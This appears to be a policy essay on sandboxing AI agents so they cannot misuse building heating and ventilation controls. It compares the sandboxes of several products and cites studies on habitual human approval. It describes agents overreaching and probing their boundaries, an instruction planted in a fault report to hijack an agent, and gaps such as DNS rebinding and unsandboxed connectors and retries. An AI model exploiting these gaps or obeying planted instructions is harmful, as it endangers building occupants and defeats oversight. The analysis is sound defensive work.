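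In the segmented tower, the booking page in the buffer network could serve as the gateway. An agent might use it to request cooling on the tenant's own floors, between 18:00 and 22:00, at no less than 21 °C. If the page also passed on any other set point typed into it, the tower would no longer meet the requirement.

R depends on what an agent can do, regardless of what it intends. AISI drew a similar lesson from its incident in July 2026, writing that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. A month of good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a sandbox works. To test it, somebody has to try to open the server's page from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails.

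R does not include people. An agent with access to email could ask the building manager to turn off the ventilation, and the manager might do it. A sandbox that allows email cannot prevent this, so the manager needs to make a habit of confirming unusual requests by phone.

### Seven guarantees

R can grow in four ways: the agent can find a new address, obtain a login, change its own limits, or hand work to a program that the limits do not cover. Preventing each of these takes one guarantee. The gateway needs its own guarantee, because it protects nothing if it passes on every command. Revocation and records make it possible to stop the agent and repair what it did when something else has failed.

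| Guarantee | Reason | Where to enforce it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny local as well as internet addresses unless listed | Building equipment usually has local addresses | A filter on the agent's computer and the building's firewall | A user approves the server, or a listed name leads to an unexpected address |
| No inherited credentials | A login carries all its owner's rights | The program that starts the agent, and the server that issues accounts | The agent works in a browser with open sessions |
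| Enforcement outside the agent's control | An agent that can edit its limits effectively has none | The operating system, a separate machine or the network | The agent can change the settings, or an allowed service has its own way out |
| The same limits for everything the agent starts | The agent could otherwise delegate what it may not do | Whatever starts new programs, connectors and agents | A connector or a scheduled program runs outside the sandbox |
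| Bounded physical commands, with human approval where harm is possible | An allowed command can carry a harmful value | The gateway | Harmless commands add up to a harmful one, or the approver clicks by habit |
| Prompt revocation | A set point outlasts the agent that sent it | The gateway and the account server | A session stays valid, or nobody restores the old settings |
| Records that identify the agent | Staff cannot undo changes they cannot trace | The gateway | The agent uses a person's login |

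For a meeting room, the gateway might accept temperatures from 21 to 25 °C, allow one change every 15 minutes and cancel each change at 18:00 so that forgotten settings don't stay in force. The gateway also needs a limit on total demand, because if agents in 40 rooms all request 21 °C at 14:00, they could overload the chillers even though each request is within bounds. For commands such as stopping the ventilation on a floor, the gateway should either not accept them or wait for a person's approval.

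To revoke an agent's access, somebody has to block its account, which stops new commands, and also withdraw the commands already in force. AISI took an hour to stop its runs, which would be too slow against an agent as fast as those in Booz Allen's mock factory. The building manager should therefore be able to cut off an agent at the gateway within minutes, without first finding out which tenant it belongs to. Credentials that expire after 15 minutes would limit the damage even if nobody noticed a problem.

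A useful record would list the agent, the person it was working for, the command, the time, the gateway's decision and the value before the change. A technician can then use the old value to restore the setting without guessing. The December 2025 principles also recommend a separate identity for AI systems.

### How current products compare

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents made mainly for programmers. Both can run on the user's computer, and both companies publish detailed descriptions of their sandboxes. Chrome, Apple's operating systems and Android require websites or apps to get permission before contacting devices on the local network. This permission is narrower than an agent sandbox, but it may apply to an agent that runs as an app or in a browser.

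| Guarantee | Claude Code | Codex | Chrome | Apple | Android 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny local and internet addresses | Sandbox off by default; when on, new hosts need approval | Commands have no network access by default; an optional filter blocks private addresses | Websites need permission for local requests; opening a local page does not | Apps need permission for the local network; Safari and Terminal tools do not | Updated apps need permission; older apps keep access |
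| No inherited credentials | Commands can read credential files unless the user lists them | Cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts; local profiles can block chosen files | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Enforcement outside the agent | Operating system, with a route for retrying commands outside | Operating system; leaving the sandbox normally needs approval | Browser | Operating system | Operating system |
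| Same limits for everything started | Child processes and subagents, but not connectors | Child processes and subagents, but not connectors | Pages embedded in a site need its permission | Helper programs share their app's permission | Applies to each app |
| Bounded physical commands | No | No, but connector actions labelled destructive need approval | No | No | No |
| Prompt revocation | Changes to file limits apply from the next command | User can stop a subagent or switch to read-only | User can withdraw permission | User can withdraw permission | User can withdraw permission |
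| Records that identify the agent | A separate proxy can log traffic | Activity log available, with export off by default | Permission list only | Permission list only | Permission list only |

Codex comes closest to denying local addresses by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the commands it runs have no network access unless the user turns it on. The user can then add a filter that blocks every destination not on a list. The filter also blocks private addresses, which are valid only inside one network, even when a listed name points to them. If the user turns on network access without the filter, the commands can reach everything the laptop can, including the management server. Even with the filter, a command can reach a private address if the name points to a public address when Codex checks it and to the private one a moment later. OpenAI says its check reduces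 this risk without eliminating it, and advises users who face hostile name servers to filter traffic at a lower level too.

OpenAI does not give Codex open-ended outbound access in its own offices and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. It has turned on a local-access setting so that Codex can work with programs on the same computer. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that this setting also turns off the guard for private networks. If a tenant copied the setting for its programmers, only the list of destinations would keep Codex away from the building's server.

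According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox requires approval for each new host but has no separate protection for the rest of an office network. If a user approves an internal hostname that resolves to a private address, the sandbox allows the connection. The sandbox blocks UDP, which ordinary BACnet/IP uses, so a command inside it could not send BACnet/IP messages to a controller. The command could still open the server's web page if the user had approved the server.

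The two products also behave differently when their sandbox cannot start. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, as it always does on Windows unless the user installs a Linux layer. On a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if it cannot enforce the chosen limits. Refusing is the better default for a building because the landlord cannot see that a sandbox is missing. An administrator can set Claude Code to refuse too.

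Permission rules can create a subtler weakness. A Claude Code user who tires of approving a command can write a rule that always allows it. If the command later fails inside the sandbox, the rule can let it run again outside the sandbox without a prompt. Administrators can disable these retries.

For buildings, the most important gap is that both sandboxes cover the commands an agent runs but not connectors such as MCP servers. In Claude Code, a connector on the user's computer runs with the user's full access. A resident or an office manager would install a connector to control the heating, so the sandbox would not cover it. Subagents get the same limits, but OpenAI's *Subagents* notes that they also inherit any loosening of those limits by the user during the session, so one hurried decision can apply to all of them.

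The remedy is to put the whole agent inside a boundary. Anthropic describes a container, an isolated environment on the user's computer, with no network connection of its own. Traffic can leave only through a proxy outside the container, which can allow listed destinations, add credentials and log the traffic. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly recommends isolated machines that can contact only approved endpoints.

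Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder instead of the real password, which the proxy substitutes when the request goes out. Like a design in Meta's Muse, this prevents theft of the password but not misuse of the account. An agent that books cooling therefore needs its own account, whose rights the landlord has limited.

### Local network permissions

Chrome's prompt protects routers and other devices from hostile websites. Thompson (2025) announced it for Chrome 141 in *Intent to Ship*. It applies when a website on the public internet makes a request to a local address, and MDN's *Local network access* lists the types of request that such permissions cover, from loading an image to opening a continuous connection. But WICG's *Local Network Access*, the draft specification, notes that Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, does not check ordinary navigation.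 The management server's page therefore opens without a prompt whether an agent or the office manager types its address into the browser.

The specification also lets a browser treat one approval as covering every device on the local network. An employee who approved a printer company's website could therefore give that site access to the building's server. Google (2025) planned a policy that would let companies grant or refuse the permission for particular sites in advance, so employees would no longer make that choice for those sites.

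macOS asks the user once whether an app may access the local network and remembers the answer. Apple's *TN3179* lists exceptions for Safari, programs with administrator rights, and command-line tools that a user starts from Terminal, which is how many programmers start their agents. Companies also cannot set the permission through their device-management software.

Apple's definition of "local" covers only addresses that a computer can contact without going through a router, and it excludes VPN connections. In the tower, an app therefore needs permission to contact the management server while the server is on the tenant's office network. Once the landlord moves the server behind a router or firewall, the app no longer needs that permission, and the firewall has to control access instead.

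Google's *Local network permission* describes stricter rules for Android 17, which blocks local traffic by default for apps updated for that version. Other apps keep their access for now. An app that already has another "nearby devices" permission, such as one for Bluetooth, gets local access without a new prompt. Android also offers a system menu where the user picks a single device, which the app can then contact without broad access. This menu comes closer to the reachability requirement than anything else in these permissions, but it does not limit which commands the app sends.

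None of the five products can distinguish a request for 21 °C from one for 12 °C, because they control access to files, programs and network destinations, not the contents of messages. Only the gateway can enforce physical limits, so the landlord would still have to set them there even if every laptop had a perfect sandbox.

### Approval by habit

Asking a person to approve each risky action is a weak safeguard because people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. To find out how carefully people read them, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent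 early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that the check was better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it missed 11 per cent and asked for more independent confirmation. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is the same idea as keeping equipment out of R.

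In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40 and 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that appeared in prompts, depending on their assigned permission setup. Letting users write their own rules in advance did not help. In the initial sample of 94 people, those rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than prompts did. This is a reason to set limits on equipment at the building level instead of leaving them to each agent's user.

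Experience with real code suggests that reviewers increasingly approve agents' work out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65 per cent became more approving and 35 per cent less. The overall shift towards approval could have reflected justified trust in better code, but the reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which fits habit better.

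Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A building manager would have the same trouble with a prompt that gave only an object number and a value, but could answer "Turn off the ventilation on floor 12 until 18:00?" Software practitioners' accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest also showing whether an action can be undone.

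Asking a person to review more of an agent's actions can make oversight less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and finds that the reviewer with more to check can let more harm through. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

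People seem to pay more attention when a decision is more substantial. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts, although many rejected plans were probably turned down for their quality, not their safety. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, which fits its own study only if such reviews are rare. For the tower, that means strict limits on ordinary requests, so that the building manager gets perhaps two approval requests a week and has time to read them.

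### Why two barriers may be worth only one

Suppose agents try 100 times to send an out-of-bounds command, which must get past both a sandbox on the laptop and the building's firewall. Each barrier fails 1 time in 100, a rate invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on a given attempt is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the expected number of crossings over 100 attempts is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. If the failures always coincide, the second barrier adds nothing, and the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

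Most real arrangements lie in between. Let c be the chance that the second barrier fails when the first has failed. The expected number of crossings is then 100 × 0.01 × c, which equals c. If the second barrier fails in one out of ten such cases, the expected number is 0.1, ten times the figure for independent barriers.

Barriers tend to fail together when they depend on the same thing. In Claude Code, one permission rule can remove both the prompt and the sandbox. Two filters that use the same list of addresses will both miss a server that is not on it. The laptop's sandbox and the landlord's firewall are less likely to fail together, because different people configure them on different machines. They still could if the tenant asked for an exception in both to make a new app work.

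A person who approves requests by habit adds little protection to a sandbox. If the building manager caught dangerous requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 86.4 per cent would get through. With a sandbox that fails 1 time in 100, 100 dangerous requests would then lead to about 0.86 crossings (100 × 0.01 × 0.864), hardly better than the 1 expected with the sandbox alone.

The average can also mislead, because a misconfigured barrier does not fail at random. If a firewall has a 1 per cent chance of containing a wrong rule, most buildings will have no crossings, but in one out of 100 every attempt will succeed. An agent that keeps trying different routes is likely to find the wrong rule. Regular tests from inside the sandbox help more against this than a third barrier from the same supplier.

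### Misused, hijacked and overreaching agents

The guarantees work best against an overreaching agent, because its user isn't trying to defeat them. For example, an employee asks an agent to cool a meeting room by two o'clock. The agent tries the management server but cannot connect, and it has no login to use. It then requests 19 °C through the gateway, which refuses, and 21 °C, which the gateway accepts. The room may still be too warm at two, and the agent has to report that. The guarantees are most likely to fail afterwards, when the annoyed employee gives the agent a colleague's password or approves every prompt it raises.

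The guarantees limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they don't prevent the hijacking. If an attacker plants an instruction in a fault report to turn off the ventilation, the agent can't carry it out, because the gateway's list of permitted commands doesn't include stopping the ventilation. The attacker could still cause a nuisance by having the agent set every permitted room to 25 °C, but those settings would expire at 18:00.

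Hijacking also threatens the approval step. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that wear reviewers down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries. The gateway should therefore write the approval request from the command it receives and never display the agent's description. It should also limit how many requests an agent can make per hour.

A malicious user, such as a former employee, can run Codex or Claude Code without a sandbox or approval prompts, or use a different agent. Denied addresses, hidden credentials and limits on subagents then give no protection unless the building enforces its own versions. The remaining protections are the firewall, the gateway's limits and the cancellation of employees' accounts on the day they leave. An insider with a valid account could still send any command within the gateway's limits, so the landlord should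 set those limits assuming that someone will one day try to do harm within them.

### The cost to useful home agents

These guarantees would make home agents less convenient. People want an agent that finds a new lamp, notices an open window and turns down the radiator without asking about each step. Denying access by default stops the agent from discovering new devices, and Google says that home automation apps on Android need broad, lasting access to the local network. Programmers face a similar problem with coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

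Asking the resident to approve every change would work badly. In a home with 30 connected devices that each change four times a day, the resident would get 120 prompts a day and would stop reading them within a week. If the hub (the gateway in this case) let the agent change lights freely and keep rooms between 17 and 23 °C, it would need to ask only about things like the oven or a portable heater. Frequent prompts would also defeat the purpose for residents who use an agent because they cannot easily get to a switch or thermostat.

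An agent with no access to the home network can still control devices through the maker's cloud service, but the heating may then stop responding to it when the internet connection fails, and the maker learns more about the household. Letting the agent reach only the hub's address on the home network avoids both problems if the hub can enforce limits. Android's single-device menu would suit this arrangement.

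In most homes, strict limits are probably worth imposing for boilers, ovens and locks, but not for lamps. An office landlord has less reason to relax the limits, because tenants' agents need only a few building functions and the people in the next office have not agreed to any risk.

### Who should be responsible

Krans and Idzikowski ask who is responsible for the boundary between an agent recommending an action and taking it autonomously, but they leave the question open. A sensible principle is to assign each guarantee to the party that can enforce it most reliably. In the tower, this means dividing the guarantees among at least three parties.

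The agent's developer should make safe settings the default, because few people change defaults and the developer can set them for millions of users. The sandbox should cover connectors and block local addresses by default, and the agent should not run without it. The developer should also give each agent an identity that other systems can recognise. But the developer cannot know which address in a particular building belongs to a boiler, or what temperature is dangerous there.

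The maker of the controllers or the home hub knows what the equipment can safely do. It can ship products that have limits already set, check who is sending each command, and offer separate accounts for agents, but these improvements mostly reach new equipment. For old devices, Krans and Idzikowski recommend sending all communication through a hardened gateway, which somebody at the building has to buy and install.

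The building owner should be responsible for the gateway, the physical limits and the power to cut off an agent, because only the owner can decide what an agent may do to the building's ventilation, and only the owner's barriers still work against a malicious user. Many landlords have no security staff and did not invite the agents in. That is a good reason for device makers to supply gateways with cautious settings that a building manager can use without training, and for the controls contractor to maintain the gateways under its contract. The decision should still stay with the owner, because the developer will never see the plant room.

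The tenant also has a role because it chooses which agents its employees use and can lock the agents' settings centrally. A lease could require the tenant to keep agents off the management server and to tell the landlord which agents have accounts on the booking page. It could also name the person the building manager should call when cutting off an agent.
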